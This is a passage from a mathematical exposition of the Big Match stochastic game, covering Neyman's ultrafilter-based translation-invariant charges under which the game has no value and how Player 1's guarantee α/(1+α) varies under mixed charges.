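The same play has a very different payoff under the running average. For the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy with N = 99 and p = 0.005, some suitable sequence has a share of safe rounds that tends to 0.995 and a W below 0.01. Since a wrong stop is at most 0.01 more likely than a right one, the probability that Player 1 never stops is above 0.97, and his expected long-run average is more than 0.96. Under the charge built from the unsafe windows, his payoff is below 0.01. When a long unsafe run comes, his counter is usually so high that he almost certainly continues through it.

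#### A charge fixed in advance

In this proof, the charge depends on Player 1's strategy. Neyman also constructs a single charge ν for which Player 1 cannot guarantee any positive payoff, even if he knows ν before choosing his strategy. Under ν, Player 2 cannot hold Player 1's payoff below 1/2, so the Big Match has no value.

For this charge, Neyman fixes infinitely many disjoint windows of each length k before play. He takes a limit along an ultrafilter over the windows of length k, then another as k grows. If Player 2 draws his declarations as before, only a fraction pᵏ of the windows of length k are entirely unsafe. But the set of their indices can still belong to the ultrafilter, because an ultrafilter can contain sets that make up only a small proportion of the indices.

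Neyman proves that every event of positive probability contains a sequence for which this happens at every length k. The event that W + pS is at most p has positive probability, because the expectation of W + pS is exactly p. Player 2 can therefore choose a sequence with both properties. Under ν, the safe rounds in that sequence have weight 0, and Player 1 gets at most p. The proof gives no explicit formula for ν, because the existence of these ultrafilters depends on Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice.

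Player 1's guarantee can also lie strictly between 0 and 1/2. Consider the mixture αρ + (1−α)ν, where ρ is a charge built from the intervals 1 to n and α is between 0 and 1. Player 2 can arrange for the safe rounds of a live game to have no weight under ν, so they count only through ρ, while a permanent payoff of 1 keeps its full weight. Player 1 therefore faces the same problem as in a Big Match where continuing in a safe round gives a payoff of α instead of 1.

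In that game, Player 2 can declare each round unsafe with probability α/(1+α). A stop is then worth α/(1+α), and so is continuing, since α·(1 − α/(1+α)) is the same number. Kohlberg's theorem gives Player 1 a strategy that guarantees this amount to within any ε > 0, and the same strategy works in the original game under the mixture. His best guarantee is therefore

α/(1+α),

which is 0 for α = 0, 1/3 for α = 1/2 and 1/2 for α = 1. Every number from 0 to 1/2 is his best guarantee under some translation-invariant charge. Player 2's bound remains 1/2 throughout, so the game has a value only when α = 1.

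For other stochastic games, Neyman leaves open when the choice of charge lowers Player 1's guarantee and which amounts can occur.
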